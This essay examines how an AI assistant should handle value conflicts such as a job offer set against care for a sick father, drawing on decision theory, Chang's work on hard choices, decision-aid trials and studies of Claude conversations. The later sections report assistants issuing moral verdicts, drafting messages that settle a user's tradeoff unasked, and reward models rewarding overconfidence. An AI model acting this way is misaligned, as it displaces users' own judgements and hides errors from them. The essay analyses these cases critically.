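The rules also have to cover choices under risk. Caspar Hare posed the standard puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, in "Take the Sugar" (2010). Suppose a friend seals a letter accepting the job in one envelope and a letter declining it in another, then shuffles them. The user will pick an envelope and send the letter inside. If she picks the left one, the friend will also help with her paperwork, which is worth 2 extra points on both care and work whichever letter is inside. Should she pick the left one?

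The option with the bonus has the higher expected value whatever her weight is. The right envelope gives an even chance of Stay, at 20 + 70*w*, or Move, at 90 − 70*w*. The *w* terms cancel, so it averages 55 at every weight, while the left envelope averages 57.

Comparing the envelopes state by state gives no such result. If the left one holds the letter declining the job, she is choosing between Stay at 92, 22 and Move at 20, 90. If it holds the acceptance, she is choosing between Move at 22, 92 and Stay at 90, 20. Her permissible weights settle neither comparison, so she knows she wouldn't prefer the left envelope if she could see inside both. Some philosophers conclude that she may pass up the bonus, since a friend who shared her values and had looked inside wouldn't urge her to take it.

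Hare's title gives the opposite advice, and there are good replies on his side. The friend is silent only because, knowing which life is in which envelope, the friend faces the user's original hard choice. That silence isn't a reason against the bonus, because the user is choosing between two gambles, and the left one offers the same chances of the same two lives, each slightly better. This is the idea behind stochastic dominance, a principle for ranking gambles by their chances. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses the principle for preferences like the user's.

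One might try to make the state-by-state method more decisive by treating "no preference" as a tie. A gamble would then win if it was better in one state and not worse in any other. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley points out that this ranking can go in a circle. Three gambles on the roll of a die show how:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Improved Stay | Move | Stay |
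| Y | Stay | Improved Stay | Move |
| Z | Move | Stay | Improved Stay |

X gives a better outcome than Y if the die shows 1 or 2, Y a better one than Z on 3 or 4, and Z a better one than X on 5 or 6. In every other comparison the user has no preference. Yet the three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes, so ranking them in a circle makes no sense. Thornley therefore keeps the stricter principle, which ranks one gamble above another only if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. That principle doesn't rank the envelopes.

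An assistant should take the bonus, because one method recommends it and the other makes no recommendation either way. The case for taking it gets stronger when the choice is repeated. If an assistant always picked the right-hand envelope for a hundred users, it would send about 50 acceptances and 50 refusals, much as if it had always picked the left-hand one, but none of the users would get the bonus of help with their paperwork.

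### What a hundred calendar clashes add up to

Few people will ever face Gustafsson's four offers or Hare's envelopes, but small choices between the same two values come up every week. Suppose the user stays for now and lets the assistant settle clashes between visits to her father and meetings at work. There are 100 in six months. Each puts 10 points at stake, and there are 20 clashes of each kind:

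| Care at stake | Work at stake | Break-even weight | Visits kept | Meetings kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 | 0.3 | 18 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 19 |

Anyone with the scores can compute the weighting this record implies. If a visit is worth 7 points of care and the meeting 3 points of work, and *w* is the weight on care, the visit is worth more when 7*w* exceeds 3(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 0.3. In general, the break-even weight is the work points at stake divided by the total points at stake. Keeping the visit implies a weight at or above break-even, and keeping the meeting implies one at or below it. The next step is to find the weight that fits the most decisions. Here, any weight between 0.3 and 0.4 fits 86 of the 100, while one between 0.5 and 0.6 fits only 64.

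So the assistant has acted much like someone who gives care a weight of about 0.35, although nobody chose that number. It might come from a setting that protects whichever event has more attendees. By contrast, the designers of the liver allocation rules that Wang describes had to write their parameters down. If another system treated the calendar as evidence of what the user wants, it would recommend the new job by 65.5 to 44.5.

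A better inference would allow that she may have no single weight. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some options can't be ranked, and show how choice data put bounds on both. Their method, which they apply to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio, describes a population of choosers, but the same caution applies to one person's calendar. A record of what the assistant did can't establish that she would have done the same.

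The recorded decisions are also wasteful. Each was permissible, since its break-even weight lies within her range of 0.3 to 0.7, but together they preserved only 188 points of care and 388 of work. The assistant would have done better on both criteria, preserving 194 points of care and 404 of work, if it had kept all 20 visits of the first kind, 9 of the second and no others. The loss comes from inconsistency, such as giving up a visit worth 7 points for a meeting worth 3 on one day and a meeting worth 7 for a visit worth 3 on another. When effects add up like this, the assistant can avoid the waste only by using the same cutoff throughout. Any cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 would work, so consistency requires a weighting but doesn't determine which one. The effects may not simply add up, though, since ten missed visits in a row could hurt her father far more than ten spread over six months.

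Remembering past choices is the easiest remedy, and it prevents the waste, but it can give an arbitrary early choice too much influence. If the assistant happened to keep the meeting in an early clash of the first kind, it would have to keep the meeting in all 80 clashes of the other kinds to stay consistent. Memory works well only once the user has approved the cutoff the assistant is applying.

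Reporting the pattern gives her a chance to do that. The assistant could tell her it has moved 70 visits and 30 meetings, and show her a few typical cases. This is better than telling her that her weight on care is 0.35, which presents the assistant's habit as a fact about her. A report every six months comes too late for the visits she has already missed, so the first one should come after about ten clashes.

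Asking periodically lets the assistant raise the question before the pattern forms, but it interrupts the user more often. The assistant needn't ask about every clash. It could show her two from the middle of the table, ask which event she would keep in each, and apply her answers until she changes them or her father's health changes. It should apply them only to the calendar, because a user who would skip a Tuesday visit for an important meeting hasn't said that she would move to another city.

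## Why it matters that the user makes the tradeoff

Keeping weightings the user hasn't approved out of the advice takes work from the assistant, and often from the user too. An assistant that simply told her to stay would finish sooner, and for some users that would be the right advice. The reason for the extra work is that it gives the user ownership of the tradeoff, meaning that she knowingly sets how much of one value she gives up for another. People defend ownership on grounds of commitment, autonomy, responsibility and the risk of error. The argument from commitment works only if Chang is right about hard choices, and the argument from the risk of error supports something weaker than ownership.

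### Committing and drifting

If the user's reasons favour neither staying nor moving, it is unclear how she could choose for a reason. Chang answers in *Hard Choices* that reasons have two sources. "Given" reasons come from facts outside the chooser, such as how much help her father needs, while "will-based" reasons come from the chooser herself. When the given reasons are on a par, a person can commit to some feature of one option and so create a new reason to take it. The user might commit to being there for her father in his last years, which would give her a reason to stay that she lacked before. Staying could then become what she has most reason to do.

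Commitments in this sense, unlike promises, don't need anyone else's acceptance and don't bind the person later. The user could withdraw hers the next morning, though she would still have to live with anything she had done because of it, such as turning down the job.

The alternative is to drift, which means choosing an option on purpose, but only because it is easiest or safest or would please one's parents, without standing behind any feature of it. If the user lets the offer lapse because she can't face writing to the employer, she has drifted into staying. Her father gets the same care as if she had committed to him. Chang thinks drifting is rational too, since the given reasons don't count against it. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, her strongest criticism of drifting is that it "would be a shame".

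In the same interview, Chang compares an AI system that ranks such options to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person and live in a particular city. None of these choices has to be bad, but a child who goes along with all of them becomes the person her parents had in mind. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports that Chang made a related claim in a 2025 talk, that a machine can predict how someone would commit but can't commit for them. Suppose the assistant has read the user's email for years and is 90% sure that she would commit to her father. On Chang's view, the new reason to stay doesn't exist until she commits, so even a correct prediction doesn't entitle the assistant to decline the job for her.

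This argument is weaker than it may seem. A user who is advised to stay can still commit to either option, but she may not realise it. If the assistant writes that staying is better overall, she will probably think her reasons have settled the matter. The assistant could avoid this by telling her that neither option is better and then, if she wants to know, which way it would lean. Many users would not have committed anyway. Chang says that choosing a toaster or a hairstyle can be a hard choice, and she suspects that most of her readers drifted into their hairstyles. Hardly anyone would have committed to a toaster, so an assistant that picks one takes little away from the user.

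One can also doubt that commitments create reasons at all. Chang argues that committing can't be reduced to wanting, believing or intending, because it consists in willing something to be a reason. Someone who wills this presupposes that it can work, just as someone who stipulates a word's meaning does. Chang also finds it implausible that a principle independent of the will could make a person's reasons depend on such an act. She concludes that if commitments change our reasons, they do so by creating them. A sceptic can deny that commitments change our reasons, since presupposing that an act can work doesn't show that it can. A person who prays for rain also presupposes that prayer can work. The worry that people could justify anything by willing it is easier to answer. Chang lets will-based reasons decide only when the given reasons are on a par, so the user can't justify the daily commute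 just by committing to it.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang is trying to build the idea into software using simplified models. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates and prompt the hiring committee to clarify what matters most. For personal choices, her team is prototyping an app that checks whether a choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and then elicits possible commitments from the user. The last step needs care because an app that offers "I am someone who puts family first" as a possible commitment is also suggesting an answer.

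### If there is a right answer

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, defends Chang's view but concedes to its critics that if one job really were ideal for him, it would be absurd to ignore that just because the decision is personal. He denies that hard choices have an ideal option. In ordinary decisions, he says, people are detectives looking for the best option, but in hard choices they are authors. Philosophers who think there is always a right answer, such as Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, would reply that the user is still a detective. If so, an assistant that keeps quiet may be withholding evidence.

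The objection would be decisive against an assistant that said nothing, but an assistant that declines to rank the options can still help a lot. It can find out whether her father would move, explain which losses she would have to mind more for staying to be the better choice, and remind her that she has turned down two promotions for his sake. All of this would be useful to a detective. The assistant withholds only a verdict that depends on a weight nobody has established.

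The case is different when the assistant has good evidence of how she weighs her values. If her messages over the past year have consistently put her father first, the assistant should tell her so and ask whether that still holds. Keeping this to itself for fear of influencing her would let her down.

Some users will still lose out, because a person who would have followed a correct verdict may not be able to work one out from facts and hints. If there is always a right answer, Chang's argument does nothing to offset that loss, since the choice is already settled and leaves nothing for a commitment to decide.

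### Authorship and delegation

Raz's argument is broader because it doesn't require the options to be on a par. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Even if staying is the better choice, she is less the author of her life if someone steers her into it. An assistant that passes off its own weighting as a neutral calculation threatens her independence, even if things turn out well.

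The strongest reply is that delegating a choice is itself an exercise of autonomy. People often leave decisions to doctors, spouses and financial advisers. If the user says "you decide", an assistant that refuses overrides her decision. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to someone need not have any of these effects, and they note that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they willingly give up authority. Losing a skill need not have them either, as when someone who relies on GPS can no longer navigate by the stars.

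A user can delegate a tradeoff only if she knows there is one. A user who writes, "I've gone over staying and moving for weeks and I can't face it any more. You pick," knows that either choice means giving something up, and she has decided to let the assistant choose. The assistant can recommend an option and give its reasons, and she is free to ignore the recommendation.

Suppose she instead asks, "Which is better?" She may believe that the assistant can work this out, as it could work out which of two trains is faster. If it answers "staying", she will mistake a judgement about her father and her career for a fact. The assistant should first tell her that the answer depends on how much each matters to her.

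She may instead ask only for help replying to the employer, and the assistant drafts a gracious letter explaining that she can't leave her father. The assistant has then made the tradeoff for her, and she may send the letter without noticing. Delegation can't justify this, because she never asked anyone to make the tradeoff.

An assistant that respects autonomy can therefore give blunt advice to someone who knows what she is asking for. But a user who writes "you pick" at two in the morning, after her father has had a fall, might not stand by that a few hours later. The assistant can tell her what it thinks immediately, but wait for her to confirm the decision before sending the letter.

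### Responsibility and regret

The user will have to explain her choice to her father, her brother and herself. If she made the tradeoff, she can tell them what mattered to her. Even if the choice works out well, telling them that the assistant scored one option higher would explain very little, and she couldn't defend a weight she had never seen.

Many people would rather not have that responsibility. If the user moves and her father dies that winter after a fall, she might find it easier to bear if someone else had told her to go. Wanting that relief isn't foolish, and an assistant shouldn't make her carry the whole burden for her own good. It can honestly tell her that neither choice would be a mistake and, if she asks, which one it would pick. It shouldn't tell her that the decision followed from the numbers, because she would lose that comfort once she found out where they came from.

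A separate claim is that people regret a choice more when someone else made the tradeoff. Some conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues seem to fit this claim. Users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in this way in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in 1.5 million. The true number may well be higher, since most people who regret a message don't tell the software. But people also regret messages they wrote without help, and the study has no comparison group to show whether Claude's help made regret more likely.

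### What patient decision aids change

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out a medical decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out which features matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants in total. The trials covered 71 decisions, including cancer screening, heart treatment and joint replacement, and compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. Differences given in points are on scales from 0 to 100.

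| Outcome | Trials | Participants | With a decision aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the options | 107 | 25,492 | 11.9 points higher |
| Accurate view of the risks | 25 | 7,796 | 1.94 times as likely |
| Choice matches informed values | 21 | 9,377 | 1.75 times as likely |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 58 | 12,104 | 10.0 points lower |
| Conflict from unclear values | 55 | 11,880 | 7.9 points lower |
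| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 21 | 4,348 | 0.72 times as likely |
| Regret | 22 | 3,707 | No clear difference |

The third row is the most directly relevant to ownership. If 40 in 100 patients under usual care made an informed choice that matched their values, a ratio of 1.75 would raise that to 70. The evidence for this row is weaker than for the others. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary of the review, explains that confidence is only moderate because so few of the trials reported this outcome.

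The results suggest that people can play a larger part in a decision about values and come out less confused. Using a decision aid during a consultation added only about a minute and a half, and using one beforehand made no clear difference to the consultation's length. Fewer patients left the decision to the clinician, although that doesn't show whether they enjoyed taking part.

The trials don't support the claim about regret. Regret was on average 1.2 points lower with the aids (95% confidence interval from 3.1 points lower to 0.6 points higher), so a large benefit is unlikely. This counts against defending the user's ownership of the tradeoff by promising that they will feel better later, but the argument from responsibility doesn't depend on that promise.

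The trials are limited evidence for how to design an assistant, for two reasons. A decision aid provides facts as well as help with values, so a patient may choose differently because she has learned how often an operation fails. The trials also compare decision aids with usual care, not with a well-informed adviser who recommends an option. They therefore show that helping people decide is better than leaving them with little help, but not that it is better than giving them good advice.

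Measuring how well patients' choices match their values also assumes that they have values to match. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) studied a method that asks people to choose between combinations of features and infers how much each feature matters to them. It improved the match between values and choices, but it did not make people feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. For a patient with settled priorities, a better match is a benefit even if she feels no different. It is harder to interpret for someone like the user with the job offer, because a method that infers her weights from forced tradeoffs could also produce a good match by leading her to adopt those weights and then choose accordingly.

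### Errors the user can't see

A user can often catch an assistant's factual error, but she may never discover that it weighted her values wrongly. If it wrongly assumes that her father's day centre closes on Fridays, she can correct it, and if she doesn't know either, she will find out on the first Friday. But suppose the assistant gives care a weight of 0.55 and tells her that staying is somewhat better overall. She stays, and her life goes reasonably well. She can't learn from how things turn out that a weight of 0.45 would have led to the opposite advice.

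The assistant also repeats the same mistake with everyone who uses it. Imagine a million people with this choice and these scores, whose settled but undisclosed weights on care are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. With a built-in weight of 0.55, the assistant tells all of them to stay. That advice is wrong for the half whose weight is below 0.5, and following it leaves them 14 points worse off on average by their own values. If they had asked their friends, some friends would have leaned towards family and others towards work, so the errors would not all have favoured the same option. Cherwell describes a similar concern of Chang's, that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that acting on the distortion at scale creates misalignment between AI systems and the people they serve.

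The obvious remedy is for the assistant to disclose its weighting. If it tells the user that it treated care as slightly more important, and that its advice would reverse if she disagreed, she can catch the error without having to set the tradeoff from scratch. The argument from error therefore applies only to hidden weightings, and an assistant that discloses its weighting could still recommend an option. The user does have to understand the disclosure, so instead of quoting a weight, the assistant could give her a statement she can agree or disagree with, such as "I've assumed that seeing your father once a month instead of every day would be a little worse for you than giving up this job."

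The assistant influences the user whatever it does. It decides which options to mention and how to describe them, and even the order of a list can matter. A sceptic may therefore say that the focus on weightings is misplaced. In the job example, failing to ask whether the father could move would do more harm than any choice of weight within the user's range, because it would hide an option that is better than all the others. The user's ownership of the decision is therefore a matter of degree and never complete.

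A hidden weighting makes an assistant's answer harder for the user to question. A user who can see that staying is much better for her father and much worse for her career can dispute either judgment, however the assistant words them, and ask about options it left out. If she sees only that staying scored higher, she has to accept or reject the result without knowing how the assistant reached it.

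### Value judgements in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of lost ownership in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". One rating, "value judgment distortion potential", covered the risk that the assistant's values would displace the user's. A conversation is rated "none" if Claude helps the user clarify her own values, "moderate" if she regularly relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong, and "severe" if she systematically hands her moral judgement over to Claude.

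Severe cases were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also rated the risk of distorted beliefs and of actions that don't fit the user's values. Moderate or severe risk of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. The example of the job offer and the sick father belongs with the personal topics, where the rates are highest.

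The study describes 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk to value judgements. Claude often judged people's characters, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", for example, and told users what to do, such as to leave. Users nearly always sought these verdicts and rarely challenged them. Where the risk concerned actions, Claude most often wrote complete messages for users or made decisions for them. Most of these cases involved personal relationships, and work and careers were the next most common.

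These figures measure risk. The researchers found no conversation in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted, but their method could detect distortion only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. If the argument from error is right, we would expect no such reports, because people can't report a change they haven't noticed. There would also be none if Claude had changed nobody's values, so the finding doesn't support either side. The study is also observational, and someone who asks whether her partner is toxic may already have made up her mind. To separate Claude's influence from the user's own leanings, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive a verdict or a neutral list, then compare what they chose and what they said mattered to them.

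The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so confusing "mild" with "moderate" counts as agreement. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the team used Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic's product.

The study probably misses the cases that should most worry someone who thinks users should make their own tradeoffs. It is good at finding users who ask for a verdict, because they ask explicitly. But if a user asks for a letter and the assistant writes one that settles the tradeoff for her, she has not handed over any authority, so the study would probably rate her conversation "mild" at worst. The reported rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant makes a tradeoff that nobody asked it to make.

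Users seem to like the conversations the study flags. In a separate set of conversations that people had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, or that people may have a robust wish to defer. The second explanation supports the objection that many users want relief. Either way, a developer who trains a model on user approval should expect it to learn to give more verdicts. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

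In the same user ratings, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Possible causes include changes in Claude, in who chose to give feedback, and in how much users trusted AI.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives autonomy as one reason for the Spec's design. OpenAI says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also argues that greater intelligence won't settle tradeoffs between values, because there is often no single morally correct answer that everyone could agree on. When it introduced the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its models should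 "empower users to make their own best decisions", which includes not steering them with an agenda.

OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity a default that users can override only by explicit instruction, so that any shift is visible. This comes close to distinguishing a user who asks for the assistant's view from one who never learns that there was a tradeoff. By the same logic, the user may ask the assistant to take a side on the job offer, but it shouldn't take one because she sounded fond of her father. For models that act on a user's behalf, the document recommends reversible steps over irreversible ones, balanced against finishing the task quickly. That is a reason to leave an acceptance letter in the drafts folder. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

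Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It prefers to give its models broad principles and rely on their judgement, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. An unofficial *Glossary* of the constitution defines autonomy as respect for people's right to make their own informed decisions about things "within their life and purview". By this definition, a user who doesn't know that the assistant has weighed her father against her career hasn't made an informed decision, even if she presses "send" herself. The definition also limits the right to a person's own purview, so she can decide whether to take the job, but her father has a say in whether he moves with her.

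Both companies describe the user as the one who decides, and both let an assistant give its opinion when she asks. These statements fit a user who has settled her priorities better than one who hasn't. An assistant can respect her right to decide by returning the question to her, but she may be no closer to an answer. OpenAI's phrase "own best decisions" also suggests that one option is best, while the user's difficulty is that neither staying nor moving is best.

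## What these rules cost the user, and when the cost is worth paying

An assistant that declines to rank the options takes up more of the user's time, and sometimes she ends up not deciding at all. Letting her make the tradeoff herself is usually worth this for the job offer, but rarely for a restaurant booking.

### Time, attention and missed deadlines

Suppose the user needs 20 minutes to read about three options, answer a few questions and set a minimum for each criterion. That is very little time to spend choosing a job she may hold for years, but for a two-hour dinner it is a sixth as long as the meal itself.

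The kind of question matters as well as the number. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of AI agents that decide when to ask questions, counts the questions in a session and adds a penalty for demanding or poorly justified ones. Asking a shopper for her size can be worthwhile if she hasn't mentioned it, but asking her for a price listed on the product page is avoidable. Likewise, the user with the job offer would be right to resent a question about the salary if she had already forwarded the offer letter.

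The study subtracts this demand on the user's attention from the agent's reward at a fixed rate, which again someone has to choose. An interruption budget, which limits how often the agent may ask, is easier for the user to set because she can say "no more than three questions a day" without measuring attention and quality on the same scale.

Handing the choice back also risks a missed deadline. Suppose again that a million people have this job offer and settled weights that their assistants don't know. If the assistants decline the job for all of them, the average loss is 7 points, because half would have done better by moving. If the assistants hand the choice back and one in five of those who would have moved misses the deadline, the average loss is only 1.4 points.

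The risk is low here because if the offer lapses, the user can still choose Stay, which is a good option. Missing the deadline would be much worse if she were choosing between two care homes for her father and would lose both places by waiting. In that case, the assistant should remind her more firmly or ask permission to reserve one of the places.

### Long lists and choice overload

Some users will look at three options with no recommendation and close the conversation. Psychologists have studied a similar reaction called choice overload, in which having more options can make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. In the best-known experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) let shoppers taste jams from a display of either 24 or 6. According to Loku's *choice overload jam study*, a blog post about the experiment, 3% of tasters at the large display bought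 a jar, compared with 30% at the small one.

Later results have been much less dramatic. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was virtually zero, but the effect varied considerably between studies. In some, having more options made choosing easier and left people more satisfied.

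Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) came to a different conclusion in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, published as *Choice overload*. They analyzed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four factors that alter the effect of a large assortment: the complexity of the options, the difficulty of the task, people's uncertainty about their preferences, and their goals. Once they accounted for these factors, the overall effect of a larger assortment was significant.

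Both findings can be true. If extra options discourage one in ten people who don't know what they want and encourage one in ten who do, a study with equal numbers of each will find no effect on average.

A user with an unresolved value conflict is probably more at risk of choice overload than most, because she is unsure how to weigh what she wants. She may also have to explain her choice to her father and brother. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes other experiments by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd in which the need to justify a choice was the only relevant factor that increased overload. Most of those experiments found no overload.

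Three options are a short list, since even the small jam display had six. This research gives an assistant little reason to hide the split week, but good reason not to send anyone 157 undominated options. Chernev and colleagues also found that putting off a choice and switching between options indicated overload as well as regret or low satisfaction did. An assistant can't observe regret, but it can notice when a user goes quiet or keeps changing her mind, and offer to shorten the list.

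### How people rate answers that don't commit

Users may simply dislike an assistant that won't pick a side. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such preferences in seven datasets that record which of two replies people preferred. They used a program to find features that distinguished the replies, then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant. They filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. These results are the most relevant:

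| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
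| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

The PRISM raters disliked both extremes and preferred a model that engaged with the question, but with "the right amount of balance", as Movva and colleagues put it. The last row is closest to what an assistant would tell the user with the job offer, and it barely affected which reply people preferred.

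Evasion therefore seems to be a bigger problem than declining to say which option is better. "That's a personal decision" is evasive. An assistant can leave the choice to her without being evasive by saying, "Staying is much better for your father, moving is much better for your career, and splitting the week gives you about half of each."

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a similar pattern in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* when they reanalysed PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 replies on a scale from 1 to 100. An increase of one standard deviation in refusals and disclaimers was associated with a rating about 2 points lower, while the same increase in cautious phrasing was associated with almost no change. Ratings were 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. A reply that explains three options is usually longer than a verdict, so it may not be rated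 lower. But these are correlations, and the raters were judging replies for a study rather than making a decision such as where to live.

Clarifying questions can be popular when useful answers follow them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as finding a flat or choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied. In HH-RLHF, raters often compared a clarifying question with an answer, which may be why they tended to reject the question.

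However, the questions also made people less careful. Each participant received three answers from the assistant, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as having the lock installed within a week. People who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with mistakes. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about.

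A question that lets the user express her values can also make her less likely to check what the assistant does with them. If the assistant asks about her father's needs, she may look less closely at what it then says about his care. It could ask her to check a specific assumption, such as "I've assumed he can manage alone at night. Is that right?"

People can also like an adviser that gives opinions and still not follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. The chatbots stated opinions and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers did. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic, and donations did not differ between the three groups. This is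 mildly reassuring about assistants that give opinions, though people may respond differently when facing a decision as large as moving to another city.

### What models learn from these ratings

Developers often train reward models on such ratings. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether instead of learning to be helpful where it can. They cite earlier research in which training on this dataset made models more overconfident.

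*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a related bias in reward models. Every model tested gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to wrong answers expressed with uncertainty. The paper's correction reduced this bias in all of them. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and uncertain answers higher on questions they misjudged.

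Other evidence suggests that training could instead push models toward vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the reward models favored vague replies more than the judges did. A language model trained with them might learn to write long replies that say very little, which would help the user no more than an unfounded verdict.

Neither study tested value conflicts, so they don't show whether training makes a model take sides on a job offer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how it could. When a reply has both strengths and weaknesses, raters judge it by whichever aspect stands out most to them.

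Suppose raters compare a reply that recommends staying with one that recommends moving. A rater who has just visited their own parents may choose the first, and the reward model will treat it as the better answer. If enough raters do the same, the language model may learn to recommend staying to everyone, although no rater meant that everyone should stay. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests collecting separate ratings for specific aspects of a reply. For the job offer, a developer could ask raters whether the reply described both losses accurately and whether it left the tradeoff to the user.

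### Choices that are too fast, or come at the wrong time

Wang points out that handing choices back can defeat the purpose of an agent. This probably applies to algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses as well as driving. If a passenger took five seconds to understand and answer a question, a car going 100 km/h would travel about 140 metres in that time, and it would probably be too late to use the answer.

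A trading system may have to balance return against risk thousands of times a day, too often for its owner to review each trade. She can decide in advance how much she is willing to lose in a day and how to weigh return against risk within that limit. This is a weighting, but she sets it herself and can change it after seeing a week's results. Weightings also suit frequent choices better than rare ones because small errors can average out. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, learning from forced answers led to an average loss of less than 3%, though the loss from the worst single decisions was much larger.

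A passenger in a car can choose between a smooth ride and a fast one, but pedestrians bear some of the risk, so the tradeoff isn't hers alone to make.

Wang thinks it generally makes more sense to focus on unresolved conflicts where an agent doesn't have to choose very often or very fast. Agents that work for hours unattended may have time for each decision, but the user may be asleep or busy when the agent needs an answer. *LHAW* (2026), a study of tasks that take dozens to hundreds of steps, describes how asking in such cases interrupts the user, holds up the work until she replies, and can reduce her confidence in the agent if it asks too often. In ordinary chat, questions cause little trouble and people expect them.

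### A procedure for choosing a rule

The following procedure is a synthesis of the arguments and findings above, and none of these researchers tested it as a whole. The assistant first removes dominated options and checks any facts that could change the scores. If the conflict remains, it works through these questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

1. Has the user asked for a verdict, knowing that the choice involves a tradeoff? The assistant recommends an option and says what it assumed. If she doesn't seem to know about the tradeoff, it explains that first.
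2. Does something have to happen before she can reply? The assistant follows any instruction she has left for this situation. If there is none, it does whatever is easiest to undo and tells her.
3. Is the same choice likely to come up often? The assistant asks her for a rule, applies it only to similar cases and reports the results.
4. Would a poor choice cost her little and be easy to reverse? The assistant picks an option that meets any limits she has set, then tells her what it gave up and how to change it.

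If every answer is "no", the assistant shows her the options that no other option beats, explains what she would give up by choosing each one, reminds her of any deadline, and leaves the decision to her. Even if she asks for a verdict, the assistant still needs her permission to act on it.

This table applies the procedure to three cases:

| | Restaurant booking | Search for a flat | Job offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
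| Stakes | Low | Moderate | High |
| Reversibility | Free cancellation | Easy until someone pays a deposit | Only partly reversible |
| Time available | A few hours | None, because the user is asleep | Until Friday |
| Recurrence | One-off | One-off | One-off |
| Verdict requested | No | No | No |
| Result | Book and explain | Prepare both options | Show the options and hand back |

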